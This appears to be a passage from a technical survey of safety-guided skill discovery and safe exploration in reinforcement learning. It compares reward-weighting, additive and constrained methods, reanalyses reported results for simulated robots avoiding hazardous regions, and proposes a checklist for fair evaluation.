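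These calculations show only what the reward permits. Walking straight ahead over safe ground earns 1 per step, twice as much as looping or pacing, so the problem should arise mainly where a robot runs out of room. Counting hazardous steps would reveal the problem, but safe state coverage could easily fail to show it, because it counts a hazardous cell once no matter how often the robot enters it.

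### Multiplying compared with adding

Kim and colleagues compared multiplying the reward by a classifier's output with adding the same output to the reward as a bonus. They tested both on a Cheetah controlled from camera images, which had to avoid the left side of the floor. Multiplication did better than addition with every coefficient they tried, though they acknowledge that careful tuning might have made addition work as well.

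Luan and colleagues found the same with COLLIE, though they report only one added version, with a coefficient of 1. In Ant Hole, safe state coverage fell from 1,149 to 354. In Ant North, it fell only from 1,333 to 1,161, and with five runs that difference could be due to chance.

The results were probably poor because a robot can collect a bonus added to its reward without moving. If the bonus is highest in one part of the safe area, staying there maximizes it. When the signal multiplies the reward instead, a robot that stands still gets no reward. Yang and colleagues tested the extreme case by training an agent on FoG's graded image score alone, with no skill reward. It learned only static postures, which they attribute to noise in the score.

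But some of the difficulty with adding may come from how the agent learns from the sum. Emukpere, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SLIM*, studied a simulated robot arm with three rewards: one for bringing the gripper close to a cube, LSD's skill reward, and a penalty of 1 in unsafe states. The usual approach trains one critic, a network that predicts the return, on the sum of the rewards. SLIM trains a separate critic for each reward and then proceeds as follows:

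1. Use each critic to calculate the advantage of each action, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour.
2. Rescale the three sets of advantages so that they have the same average and spread.
3. Add them with equal weights and update the policy.

With separate critics, the arm learned to pick up the cube and move it in many directions. With one critic for the plain sum of the rewards, it learned some grasping and lifting, but its movements were less varied. When the researchers rescaled the rewards before adding them, it mostly failed to pick up the cube.

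SLIM was also as safe as SASD and covered much more of the workspace. This comparison is weaker evidence about the combination rule, because SASD had no reward for approaching the cube. When Emukpere and colleagues removed that reward from SLIM, it behaved much like SASD.

Rescaling also changes how heavily a violation is penalized during training. Suppose, for simplicity, that the safety advantage is just the penalty. If half of all steps are unsafe, a violation counts as −1 after rescaling, but if only 1% are unsafe, it counts as about −10. Each violation is therefore penalized more heavily as violations become rarer, which is helpful, but the designer can no longer specify how much progress should offset one hazardous step.

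### How low the weight should be

In the crossing example, a weight of α in the hazard gives a return of 80 + 20α, so a higher α makes crossing more attractive. Yang and colleagues tried α values of 0, 0.5 and 0.8 on a Cheetah that was supposed to avoid flipping, and it flipped more often as α increased.

However, an α of 0 was not best for every robot. A Quadruped trained using FoG with the same goal and an α of 0 still flipped in fewer than 20% of episodes, and it nearly always stayed close to its starting point. With an α of 0.1, it stopped flipping and covered much more floor. Yang and colleagues conclude that an α of 0 can restrict exploration too much. A robot that can't yet walk may spend much of its time in postures that score 0, where none of its movements earn reward. A small positive α gives it some reward to learn from. These results come from three runs per setting.

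DoDont multiplies its classifier's output by 2, so an undecided output of 0.5 leaves METRA's reward unchanged, as COLLIE's neutral weight of 1 does.

COLLIE avoids restricting the agent too early by introducing the weight gradually. In training round e out of T, it uses

w_e(s) = (1 − β) w(s) + β, where β = max(0, 1 − ke/T).

At first β is close to 1, so every state has a weight of about 1 and the agent explores almost as METRA would. With k = 5, the guidance reaches full strength after a fifth of training. Halfway to that point, a state whose final weight is 0 still has a weight of 0.5. Luan and colleagues measured safe state coverage with different speeds, using five runs each:

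| Guidance at full strength | Ant Hole | Ant North | Ant Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 992 ± 188 | 1,121 ± 420 | 320 ± 91 |
| After a tenth of training (k = 10) | 1,068 ± 321 | 1,252 ± 99 | 399 ± 65 |
| After a fifth (k = 5) | 1,149 ± 127 | 1,333 ± 129 | 362 ± 95 |
| After a third (k = 3) | 1,042 ± 226 | 1,349 ± 162 | 312 ± 60 |

They chose k = 5 because it had a higher average than immediate guidance in all three tasks. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so the table is only weak evidence for any particular speed. Gradual guidance is also risky if the hazard can damage the robot, since the agent has little reason to avoid it early in training.

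### Choosing the trade-off after training

HaSD adds its learned preference reward, weighted by a coefficient α, to the skill reward. (This is a different α from FoG's, and here a higher value means more guidance.) Hussonnois and colleagues set α to 0 at the start of training, because a robot that has hardly explored shows little behavior worth comparing, and then switch to a constant value. A higher value makes the skills match people's preferences more closely but reduces their variety.

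Finding a good value of the coefficient α by trial and error would require repeating the training and collecting more human feedback for each value tried. Hussonnois and colleagues therefore developed α-HaSD, in which the policy also takes α as an input, π(a | s, z, α). At the start of each training episode, the algorithm samples a skill and a value of α, then uses that value to calculate the reward. After training, a user can choose α without giving more feedback.

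In a two-dimensional room with four hazards, the skills for α = 0 resembled those of LSD, which ignores hazards. As α increased, the skills became safer but covered less of the room. Few of the other skill sets tested beat α-HaSD's on both coverage and agreement with preferences.

The coefficient α must not be negative, because the agent would then learn the behaviour that people dislike. If the preference reward is −1 per hazardous step, an α of −1 raises the return for crossing in the example from 100 to 120. The robot could also earn 1 per step by standing in the hazard. A value of 0 is also dangerous because it turns the guidance off. If a designer leaves α adjustable after training, the software should reject any value below the lowest one that passed a safety test. Training on low values also adds episodes in which the agent has little reason to avoid the hazards.

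Hussonnois and colleagues tested how useful ordinary HaSD skills are by training a higher-level controller, which received no information about hazards, to reach goals in the same room. With HaSD's skills, the controller reached 98.5% of goals at an average safety cost of 6.7. With LSD's, it reached 99.5% at a safety cost of 12.0. Adding the preference reward therefore nearly halved the safety cost while the controller reached almost as many goals, but the robot still entered hazards. SMERL, trained on the same kind of preferences, had a lower safety cost of 3.9 but reached only 69% of goals.

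An added reward can also guide an agent when the skill reward fails. In Safety-Gymnasium, LSD did not learn useful skills for the car, the Ant or a robot dog, and HaSD relied mostly on the preference reward. In another task, people preferred the robot to push a box a long way, and with every robot tested, HaSD moved the box to more places than LSD did. Multiplying the skill reward by a weight could not have helped in the same way, because a reward of 0 stays 0 whatever the weight.

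### Capping the chance of failure

A cap on cost removes the need to guess the right penalty. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) describes a common version, which limits the expected total cost to d. Training adjusts a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as the penalty per hazardous step. In the crossing example with a cap of 0, λ rises as long as the agent crosses. Once λ passes 2.5, the penalty outweighs the reward gained by crossing, and the agent stops at the edge. If the hazard were narrower, λ would rise further before the agent stopped.

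SASD limits the probability of an unsafe state instead of the total cost. The designer supplies an indicator I(s), which is 1 if a state is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and training solves

maximise I(S, S′; Z) subject to E[I(s)] < ε,

where ε is the failure probability the designer will accept. To estimate this probability, Kim, Kwon and colleagues train a second critic, called the safety critic, to satisfy

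Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ E[Q_safe(s′, a′)].

This value is 1 in an unsafe state. In a safe state, it is the probability of a later failure, with more distant failures counting for less. If γ is 0.9 and the robot is certain to fail in 10 steps, the value is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The critic ignores everything after the first failure, which suits events such as dropping an object off a table. A limit on total cost better suits a hazard that does more damage the longer the robot stays in it.

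The policy then maximises the average of

Q_skill − λ(Q_safe − ε),

where Q_skill is the predicted return from the skill reward and λ adjusts as before.

Kim, Kwon and colleagues tested SASD on a simulated two-armed robot that handles a box, using LSD's reward to learn the skills. They counted an episode as unsafe if any of the following happened at any step:

- A joint went beyond 95% of its physical limit.
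- A joint turned faster than 10 radians per second.
- The robot experienced a contact force of 100 newtons or more.
- A hand moved faster than 2 metres per second.
- The box left the area the robot could reach.

Each training episode ran three randomly chosen skills for 100 steps each, so the robot also had to stay safe when it switched between them. A lower ε made more episodes safe. The share of safe episodes stayed almost constant when the robot switched skills more or less often than in training. It fell gradually as episodes got longer but remained above 90%.

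The constraint also helped with later tasks. The researchers trained a higher-level controller to move the box to a target position, a target orientation, or both. The controller learned faster and more safely with SASD's skills than with unconstrained skills, which almost never produced a safe episode. The researchers suggest that ruling out unsafe behaviour left the controller with fewer options to search.

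Even so, a safety rate just above 90% means that nearly one episode in ten is unsafe. In the crossing example, a cap of 0 rules out crossing by definition, but a trained system enforces it only approximately, because the safety critic can be wrong and λ takes time to adjust.

A limit on the average failure rate can also allow one dangerous skill. If one of 16 equally likely skills always fails and the others never do, the average failure rate is 6.25%, which satisfies a limit of 10%. URSA, the method in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025), applies its limit to each skill separately.

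### Choosing a rule

Weighting is the easiest rule to start with if the skill reward already produces good movement and entering the hazard is undesirable but not serious. It works best where the robot can go around the hazard, and random errors in the signal partly average out. The designer should start with a weight near 0, raise it slightly if the robot stops exploring, and check whether the robot paces at the hazard's edges.

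Adding the signal to the skill reward suits a signal learned from pairwise comparisons, which has no fixed zero. Shifting the signal by 10 at every step doesn't change the best behaviour in episodes of fixed length. But if the designer used the signal to weight the skill reward, the same shift would turn weights of 0 and 1 into 10 and 11, and the guidance would almost disappear. Adding also works better when the signal has to motivate something the skill reward doesn't, such as pushing a box. The signal's coefficient has to be high enough to deter the robot from crossing even the narrowest hazard.

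A cap is the right choice when the robot must not enter the hazard and the designer has a very reliable test for unsafe states. Reliability matters because false alarms add up over an episode. If the test wrongly flags 1% of safe steps at random, 63% of 100-step episodes will contain at least one false alarm. No policy could then keep the measured failure rate below 10%, and λ could keep rising until the penalty outweighed the skill reward. A joint-angle sensor may well be accurate enough, but an image classifier with 97% accuracy is not.

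## Testing whether the agent stays out of hazardous regions

A low weight or a penalty discourages the agent from entering a hazardous region, but the trained skills may still enter it. Checking this requires running the skills and measuring what they do. The choice of measure matters because the most common one can rank a robot that walks through hazards above one that never enters them.

### Four measures

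Papers on guided skill discovery mostly judge finished skills in four ways:

- **Safe state coverage** is the number of safe cells the skills visit minus the number of hazardous cells they visit. Kim and colleagues introduced it with DoDont. They compute coverage from 48 randomly drawn skills, with the randomness in the policy's actions switched off.
- **Safe state ratio** is the number of safe cells visited divided by the number of all cells visited.
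- **Flip rate** is the share of episodes in which the robot turns over.
- **Downstream reward** is what the skills earn on a later task, usually with a penalty for entering the hazard.

Three hypothetical robots show how the first two measures can mislead:

| Robot | Safe cells | Hazardous cells | Safe state coverage | Safe state ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explores widely | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 83% |
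| Avoids the hazard | 750 | 0 | 750 | 100% |
| Stands still | 4 | 0 | 4 | 100% |

The first robot has the highest safe state coverage, although a sixth of the cells it visited are hazardous. In this measure, each new safe cell cancels one hazardous cell. If a hazardous cell counted double, the first robot would score only 600 and the second would rank first. The order changes once a hazardous cell counts as more than 1.25 safe ones, so the ranking depends on a weight that the designer may never have considered.

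The ratio penalises the first robot but gives the third a perfect score. An agent can also score better on coverage by standing still. On Ant North, where three quarters of the plane is forbidden, the nearly motionless DIAYN agent scored −4 and METRA scored −1,426.

Both measures count each visited cell only once, so a hazardous cell that one skill crosses once counts the same as a cell that every skill crosses in every episode. The scores also depend on cell size. Luan and colleagues use cells 1 unit wide in most tests and 0.01 wide in Safety Gym, while Hussonnois and colleagues use 0.1, so scores from different tests are not comparable.

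### COLLIE on three floors

The most detailed results come from COLLIE's 2026 experiments, with five runs per method. In Quadruped North, the robot is allowed on a quarter of the floor. Humanoid Hole and Ant Hole each have four round holes near the starting point. COLLIE received 100 labelled clips for each of the two image-based robots, the Quadruped and the Humanoid.

The table gives the average safe state coverage, its standard deviation, and the safe state ratio in brackets. "Hand-made" is COLLIE with a weight the researchers wrote themselves. The DoDont agent is an online version whose classifier learns from clips gathered during training, because this setting has no recordings to start from.

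| Guidance | Quadruped North | Humanoid Hole | Ant Hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (METRA) | −200.8 ± 77.7 (21.1%) | 21.6 ± 10.8 (82.3%) | 1,179.0 ± 147.3 (74.7%) |
| Online DoDont | 115.2 ± 41.6 (76.0%) | 75.8 ± 14.5 (84.2%) | 1,132.2 ± 171.1 (83.2%) |
| COLLIE | 128.4 ± 44.6 (87.6%) | 80.6 ± 25.0 (90.5%) | 1,149.2 ± 127.1 (90.6%) |
| Hand-made | 112.6 ± 18.1 (79.8%) | 75.2 ± 9.4 (91.2%) | 1,295.6 ± 144.9 (98.9%) |

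On Quadruped North, guidance greatly increased the share of visited cells that were permitted. METRA's share was 21%, close to the 25% or so expected of a robot that spread out evenly in all directions. With guidance, the share was between 76% and 88%.

It is much less certain which kind of guidance worked best. The standard deviation describes how much single runs differ, so comparing two averages of five runs requires the standard error of their difference, √((SD₁² + SD₂²)/5). On the Quadruped, COLLIE leads METRA by 329 points with a standard error of 40, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Its lead over online DoDont is 13 points with a standard error of 27, and its lead over the hand-made weight, which Luan and colleagues intended as an upper bound on performance, is 16 points. Both of these leads could easily be due to chance.

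Two methods can still differ when their ranges overlap. The Quadruped ratios are 87.6 ± 7.5 for COLLIE and 76.0 ± 8.0 for online DoDont, a difference of 2.4 standard errors. This is fair evidence that COLLIE kept more of its movement inside the permitted area, but no more than fair, because the experiments include many such comparisons and a few will look convincing by chance.

On Ant Hole, METRA scored slightly higher than COLLIE, even though it used no guidance. The total number of visited cells is C/(2R − 1), where C is the coverage and R the ratio, so METRA visited roughly 1,780 safe cells and 600 hazardous ones, while COLLIE visited about 1,280 and 130. (These figures are approximate because they combine averages over runs.) Guidance reduced the number of hazardous cells visited by nearly four fifths, but it also reduced the number of safe ones by about 500, so the two scores were almost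 equal. If hazardous cells counted double, COLLIE would score about 1,020 and METRA about 580.

On Humanoid, the same calculation suggests that COLLIE scores higher because it travels further, not because it avoids hazards better. METRA visited only about 27 safe and 6 hazardous cells, and COLLIE about 90 and 9. The two ratios differ by only one standard error, so this test is weak evidence that guidance keeps the Humanoid out of holes. It is unclear why guidance made it travel further.

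COLLIE did best where the robot could avoid the hazardous region by walking in another direction. On Ant North, 97% of the cells it visited were permitted, compared with 20% for METRA. On Ant Range, the robot must stay inside a circle, so every skill has to stop or turn before the edge. COLLIE's share of permitted cells there was 81%, Online DoDont's fell to 37%, and even the hand-made weight reached only 94%. The skill reward favours moving in one direction for the whole episode, which probably makes an enclosed area harder than an open one.

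### An unexplained result in Safety Gym

Results were worst in Safety Gym, where a car drives among hazard circles. Luan and colleagues report a safe state coverage of −16.0 for COLLIE, −20.8 for the hand-made weight, −34.8 for both METRA and DIAYN, and −37.6 for online DoDont. A negative score means most of the visited cells were hazardous. Only 37% were safe with the hand-made weight, and 28% with METRA. Wizwand's leaderboard *Safe Locomotion on Safety-Gym Hazard* lists 40% for COLLIE.

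These numbers imply that all five cars visited about 80 cells. For the hand-made weight, −20.8/(0.74 − 1) gives 80. For COLLIE, −16/(0.8 − 1) also gives 80, and so do the figures for METRA, DIAYN and online DoDont, apart from rounding. Five differently trained cars are very unlikely to have covered the same amount of floor. One possible explanation is that the evaluation recorded 80 positions per run. Since the cells are only 0.01 wide, almost every position would fall in its own cell, and the score would measure only the share of positions inside a hazard, not exploration.

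The hand-made weight outperformed METRA by 1.9 standard errors, so it may have helped a little. It identifies hazards without error, so bad labels can't explain its poor result. The cause could be the underlying skill learning, the way the weight enters the reward, or a layout that leaves the car little safe ground.

### Reward on later tasks

A good coverage score doesn't guarantee useful skills. Luan and colleagues therefore tried the Ant skills on a movement task without further training. At each step, the robot earns 1 point plus its forward or sideways speed, whichever is higher, and loses 20 points if it is in the forbidden area. The table gives the return of the average skill and of the best one.

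| Skills | Hole, average | Hole, best | Range, average | Range, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | 210 | 244 | 210 | 245 |
| METRA | 224 | 1,193 | −1,149 | 265 |
| COLLIE | 651 | 1,252 | −913 | 674 |
| Hand-made weight | 938 | 1,165 | −596 | 718 |

METRA was almost as good as COLLIE on Ant Hole when judged by its best skill, which is unsurprising because one skill that happens to walk between two holes is enough for a good score. The average across skills is more informative if a controller or user may choose any of them.

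The researchers write that COLLIE had the highest average in every version of the task, but in their own results for Ant Range, the almost motionless DIAYN agent did much better. COLLIE's skills also left the circle often. Its average was −913, and since surviving for 200 steps earns 200 points, the average skill must have spent more than 50 steps outside to lose that much.

In another experiment, a controller learned to steer HalfCheetah skills to a goal, earning 1 point for being near the goal and losing 20 for flipping. It scored 45.3 ± 15.8 with COLLIE's skills and 21.6 ± 25.5 with METRA's. With five runs, this difference is suggestive at best. The total score also doesn't show whether the robot flipped less or reached more goals, so flips and goals reached should be reported separately.

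### Flipping and posture

Cells are a poor unit for measuring how a robot moves. A HalfCheetah that runs upright through 49 cells and flips in the fiftieth in every episode has a safe state ratio of 98% and a flip rate of 100%. Published results for METRA show a similar contrast. In COLLIE's flipping test, 89% of the cells that METRA visited counted as safe. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues trained METRA on the same kind of robot, and it flipped more than half the time.

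In a 2025 test on the image-based Cheetah, agents trained with FoG flipped over less often than those trained with METRA (over 70% of episodes) or DoDont (over 35%). All three groups covered similar amounts of ground, so the FoG agents didn't avoid flipping by standing still. LSD agents also rarely flipped, but only because they barely moved.

The DoDont figure comes from the classifier that judged floor colour instead of posture, and its example videos came from trained FoG agents. In Kim and colleagues' own test, which used a plain floor, DoDont learned to run while avoiding the rolls and flips that METRA learned. They measured this with one reward for running and another for flipping or rolling, averaged over four runs. The rewards show that the behaviour improved, but they don't measure the share of episodes with a flip, which matters to an owner worried about damage.

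Some postures have no obvious formula, so Yang and colleagues asked ten people to judge them. They drew ten skills at random from FoG and ten from METRA, paired the videos at random, and asked which robot looked more "twisted", the posture FoG was meant to learn. People chose FoG 90% of the time. In a second test, 70% of the participants chose FoG when asked which robot looked more like it was running. This second result is weak, because seven or more of the ten would choose FoG about 17% of the time if everyone guessed. The researchers did not ask participants in either test whether the postures looked safe.

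The running test used a humanoid hanging from a string because, according to the researchers, no existing skill discovery method could get the image-based Humanoid to stand up. The robot in COLLIE's Humanoid Hole test therefore probably wasn't walking. A robot that crawled around a hole would score the same on a count of floor cells as one that walked around it.

### Forbidden sides of the floor

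Kim and colleagues tested DoDont on an image-based Cheetah and Quadruped, with the left side of the floor forbidden. Agents trained with METRA went to both sides. Those trained with DoDont mostly stayed on the right and covered it well, though agents trained with a hand-written signal did even better.

Yang and colleagues ran a similar test with FoG, making the right side off limits to the Cheetah and the bottom-left area off limits to the Quadruped. FoG strongly preferred the safe areas and scored higher than METRA in both tests. The hand-written signal again did best, and it kept the Cheetah out of the forbidden side perfectly. Two groups have therefore found that learned guidance has no advantage when a designer can define the area in one line of code and the simulator can measure position.

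But DoDont failed on the Cheetah in this second test. Each test had three or four runs, so it is hard to say which result is typical. A designer should test a classifier trained on their own videos rather than rely on either result.

These regions are also the easiest to avoid, because the robot starts at or near the border and can satisfy the rule by setting off in the right direction. It never has to stop in front of a hazard or go around one.

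### HaSD with simulated and human preferences

The first test of HaSD puts a point robot in a round room with four hazards. Hussonnois and colleagues drew 2,000 skills from policies trained in five runs and plotted coverage against "alignment", the average reward from the formula that generates the preferences. LSD covered the whole room, including the hazards. HaSD kept most of that coverage and had much better alignment. SMERL, which prioritizes the preference reward over diversity, was slightly better aligned than HaSD but covered considerably less of the room.

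Alignment is an imperfect safety measure here because its formula also rewards distance from the start. The test with a higher-level controller is clearer because the researchers reported goals and cost separately. In that test, HaSD's skills nearly halved the safety cost.

The researchers then built a room with four hazards in Safety-Gymnasium and tested five robots: a point, a car, a race car, a robot dog and an ant. The robots sensed the hazards with simulated lidar, which measures distances. HaSD again offered a better balance than LSD for the point and the race car. For the other three, LSD incurred hardly any safety cost because it learned so little movement. The low cost alone therefore doesn't show that LSD is a safe method for those robots.

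The researchers also trained α-HaSD on preferences modelled on their own 1,400 answers. They scored the result by hypervolume, which is the area of the coverage–alignment plot below and to the left of the best skill sets. The score was similar to the one obtained with the formula's preferences. This shows that human answers can produce a good range of compromises between coverage and alignment, but hypervolume doesn't measure how often the robot entered a hazard.

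COLLIE's average on Ant Range was almost the same with human and simulated labels, but the standard error of the difference is 48, so a real gap of nearly 100 points could have gone undetected. The labellers in both tests also knew the rule they were meant to apply, so the tests don't show whether people would notice a hazard that nobody had described to them.

### How strong the evidence is

Guidance can strongly bias skills away from large, simple regions. On Ant North, the share of permitted cells rose from 20% to 97%, which is far too large a change to be chance, and several methods achieved similar effects on other floors. But no experiment shows that guidance guarantees avoidance. On Ant Hole, about 1% of the visited cells were inside the holes even with an error-free weight, and 9% were with COLLIE's labels. Yang and colleagues say that a score from a language or image model may not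 always be appropriate.

All these tests took place in simulation, and almost all kept the hazards where they had been during training. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) trained skills with penalties meant to make them safe and robust, and these skills worked on a real four-legged robot without extra training. But a robot that moves safely may still enter a forbidden room, and the paper calls the use of recent skill discovery methods on real robots underexplored.

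### A checklist for a fair test

1. **Use an independent measurement.** Decide where the hazards are before training, and score the skills with the simulator's true positions and angles. If the guidance signal also does the scoring, its mistakes will be invisible.
2. **Report safe and hazardous cells separately.** Readers can then choose their own price for a hazardous cell.
3. **Count hazard entries per episode.** An entry is a step from outside the hazard to inside it. Also report the number of steps spent inside and the share of episodes with at least one entry. A robot that paces across the edge has many entries, and one that parks in the hazard has a single long one.
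4. **Run enough episodes.** If 48 independent episodes contain no entry, the true rate could still be as high as 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 episodes without an entry, and below 0.1% about 3,000.
5. **Look for the worst skill.** Random skills can miss a small hazard. Suppose the skills walk in straight lines and a hazard of radius 1 lies 20 units from the start. It blocks 5.7 of the 360 degrees, so there is a 46% chance that none of 48 random skills heads for it. Testing 180 evenly spaced directions would send at least two skills into it. With longer skill vectors, start from the skills that came closest to a hazard and try similar ones.
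6. **Include simple comparisons.** Test the same algorithm without guidance, a hand-written rule if one is possible, and a robot that stands still. A method should beat the last of these on coverage and the first on hazard entries.
7. **Move the hazards.** Train on some layouts and test on others. This is only meaningful if the robot can sense a hazard, since coordinates alone don't reveal that a hole has moved. Giving the robot a sensor can cause problems of its own: Hussonnois and colleagues had to hide the lidar readings from φ because they disrupted LSD.
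8. **Change the other conditions too.** Start the robot in different places, switch skills in mid-episode and add sensor noise. When Luan and colleagues added noise on Ant Range, COLLIE's coverage fell from 362 to 321, which is within the variation between runs. If users can adjust the guidance, test the whole range they can choose from. α-HaSD coped with trade-off values between those it had trained on, but not with values outside that range.
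9. **Show every training run.** Use at least five and report the worst as well as the average, because a robot's owner will install the policy from a single run.
10. **Watch the videos.** A robot can stay out of every hazard on the map and still damage itself by rolling along the floor.

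## Limiting harm while the agent is still learning

A robot may enter hazards thousands of times while learning skills that, once finished, avoid every hazard. Suppose it spends 20 steps of each episode in a hazard at the start of training, and this number falls steadily to 0 over 5,000 episodes. The robot will have spent about 50,000 steps in hazards by the end of training.

Most methods for steering skills don't address the harm an agent can do while it is still learning. COLLIE's labels arrive only after a long unguided phase, and a self-adjusting penalty such as SASD's grows only after the agent has exceeded its limit. To limit harm from the start, the designer has to supply knowledge that the agent would otherwise gain from harmful mistakes.

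### What a safety guarantee covers

Suppose a designer allows 5 hazardous steps per episode. If this limit applies to the average over all of training, the agent can meet it by alternating between policies that spend 0 and 10 steps in the hazard. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, object that violations can cancel out in such an average, and that meeting the limit this way doesn't show that the final policy is safe to use.

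A limit on every episode usually applies to the expected cost of the policy running in that episode. If each step in the hazard has a cost of 1, a policy that avoids the hazard in 90% of episodes and spends 50 steps in it in the other 10% has an expected cost of 5, so it meets a limit of 5.

Only a limit on every step rules out such episodes. A shield can enforce this limit by blocking unsafe actions before the robot carries them out. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* notes that shielding requires some knowledge of how actions lead to danger. For example, a robot that needs 1 m to stop has to brake at least 1 m before an edge, so the shield needs information about the stopping distance as well as a map of the hazards.

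| What the limit applies to | What it still permits | What the designer typically supplies |
|---|---|---|
| The final policy | Any number of violations during training | A cost signal |
| The average over training | Bad episodes offset by cautious ones | A cost signal |
| The expected cost of every episode | Occasional bad episodes | A cost function and a safe starting policy |
| Every step | Only failures of the model or shield | A model of which actions lead to danger |

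### Exploring under a cost limit

Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, train a single exploration policy without skills. (This is Qisong Yang, not the first author of the FoG paper.) Their method, constrained entropy maximisation, solves

maximise H(ρ) subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d,

where ρ is the share of time the policy spends in each state, cₜ is the cost at step t and d is the limit per episode. Training repeats three steps:

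1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the costs.
2. Adjust the safety weight ω by adding η(average cost − d), where η is a small step size, but never let ω fall below 0.
3. Change the policy to increase a nearest-neighbour estimate of the entropy while reducing ω times the cost. Stop when the distribution of visited states has shifted by a set amount.

With a limit of 10, an average cost of 30 and η = 0.01, ω rises by 0.2. The update uses the total cost without discounting. With a discount of 1% per step, a hazardous step 200 steps into an episode would count for only 13% as much as an immediate one. Yang and Spaan give the example of an electric vehicle, whose battery capacity limits its actual energy consumption.

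Constrained entropy maximisation was tested in five simulations, with ten runs each. MEPOL, which maximises state entropy without limiting cost, explored widely but broke the safety limit. Two versions of soft actor-critic with a cost limit became safe but explored poorly in a two-dimensional room and in both Safety Gym tasks. One was rewarded only for random actions, while the other also received a nearest-neighbour novelty reward like APT's. Only constrained entropy maximisation ended with both good exploration and acceptable costs.

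But this result concerns the end of training. If an untrained policy exceeds the limit, it does so for at least one whole batch before the weight can change.

The final policy isn't certain to be safe either. Yang and Spaan prove approximate convergence, but the proof requires a strongly convex objective, which may take an extra term to achieve. Wolf and colleagues call such methods heuristic and propose a fixed penalty instead:

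minimise −H + β max(0, cost − limit)².

Here H is the entropy of the visited states and actions together. The penalty is 0 below the limit and grows with the square of any excess. For environments with finitely many states, and under some technical assumptions, they prove that the final policy comes within ε of the best entropy and exceeds the limit by at most ε on average. The number of episodes in the proof grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving ε requires 64 times as many, though they expect the method to need fewer in practice.

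Wolf and colleagues compared the fixed penalty with an earlier method that uses a self-adjusting multiplier, whose policies kept crossing the limit in both directions. In a grid world, they checked the policy at each of the last 1,000 rounds of training in ten runs. With the fixed penalty, 92% of these policies exceeded the limit by no more than 0.01, compared with 51% for the multiplier. In a task where the agent swings up a pole on a cart, the figures were 94% and 53%. A designer who stops training at an arbitrary point late in training is therefore much more likely to get a safe policy with the fixed penalty. The figures don't cover early training, when the agent knows least.

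### Starting from a safe policy

Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, point out that an agent with no information about its environment will inevitably take some actions that break the limit. Their framework, SWEET, therefore assumes that the agent knows the cost function and has a baseline policy whose expected cost is below the limit τ by a known margin κ. The baseline might be a company's existing rule-based controller, which is slow but safe.

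Suppose an episode costs 1 if there is an accident and 0 otherwise, so that the expected cost is the chance of an accident. The limit is 0.10 and the baseline's cost is 0.04, so κ is 0.06. The version of SWEET for small environments works as follows:

1. Run the baseline and estimate from the results how likely each action is to lead to each next state.
2. For every policy, calculate an upper bound U on how far the model's estimate of its cost could be wrong.
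3. Keep running the baseline until its estimated cost plus U is below τ − κ/2, or 0.07 here.
4. From then on, allow every policy whose estimated cost plus U is at most 0.10. Run the allowed policy with the largest U, because it teaches the agent most, and update the model.
5. Stop when U is small for all allowed policies.

A policy with an estimated cost of 0.06 and a U of 0.03 is allowed, but one with an estimated cost of 0.02 and a U of 0.10 is not. Although the second policy looks safer, the agent knows too little about it.

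After exploration, the agent can receive any reward and any new cost limit, and it uses the model to compute a policy that is close to the best one within that limit. This requires knowledge of actions that were too dangerous to take regularly. The agent gets it by taking them rarely. Suppose one policy always causes an accident. Running it in one episode out of 16 and the baseline in the others gives an expected cost of 1/16 + 15/16 × 0.04, or 0.10, which just meets the limit. (While the model is still uncertain, the agent has to take the risk less often.)

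Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs during exploration stays within the limit. They call this zero constraint violation, but in the example it still permits accidents in up to 10% of episodes.

The number of episodes needed is at most of the order of

(H S² A / Δ²) × (1/ε² + 1/κ²),

leaving out logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and ε the permitted loss of reward on the later task. Δ is the gap between the limit and the cost of the safest possible policy. This formula applies when the later task has no cost limit of its own.

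Without safety constraints, the corresponding figure is H S² A / ε². The paper's title is justified in that the requirement still grows as 1/ε². But Δ can't be larger than the limit itself, so the factor 1/Δ² is at least 100 with a limit of 0.10 and at least 10,000 with a limit of 0.01. If later tasks have their own cost limits, the bound grows by another factor of this kind. These are upper bounds, not predictions, but they suggest that allowing very few accidents could make exploration very slow.

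SWEET also has a version for larger environments with a simple hidden structure. At up to two steps per episode, it takes a random action with probability κ/6 at each step. In the example, this probability is 1%, and the algorithm lowers its limit from 0.10 to 0.08 to allow for the risk. The baseline's safety margin therefore determines how much the agent can explore at random.

### Learning a guide before the task

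If there is no safe starting policy, an agent may be able to learn one in a simulator. This is the approach of *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, whose method is called SaGui:

1. In a simulator that reports costs but no task reward, train a guide to move as far as possible at each step while keeping its expected cost below a limit. Violations don't matter at this stage.
2. When the task is known, train a separate policy, the student, in the target environment. Give it extra reward for actions that the guide would be likely to take. The weight of this extra reward is the student's own safety multiplier, so it shrinks as the student becomes safer.
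3. Start each episode with the student in control. As soon as it incurs a cost, let the guide take over for the rest of the episode.

The guide takes over only after the first hazardous step, so it can shorten a visit to a hazard but not prevent it. This is acceptable if the limit allows a few hazardous steps per episode, but not if a single step can do serious harm, such as a step off a cliff.

The paper proves that a guide that is safe in the simulator is also safe in the target environment, as long as the same actions lead to the same expected costs in both. The proof no longer applies if, for example, the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one.

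The researchers tested SaGui in three Safety Gym environments, with ten runs each. In the hardest, eight hazards moved to random places before every episode, and the robot sensed them with simulated lidar. Only SaGui and another method, EGPO, kept average costs within the limit throughout training on the task. EGPO had help from an expert that had already learned the task, while SaGui's guide had never seen the goal. Agents that learned from scratch broke the limit early on, and in the hardest environment they never became safe. Starting the agent with pre-trained weights and then training it on the task did not keep costs within the limit throughout training either.

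Data collection was safe when the guide did all of it, but the student then failed to learn a good, safe policy. When the student collected all the data itself, it exceeded the limit early in training.

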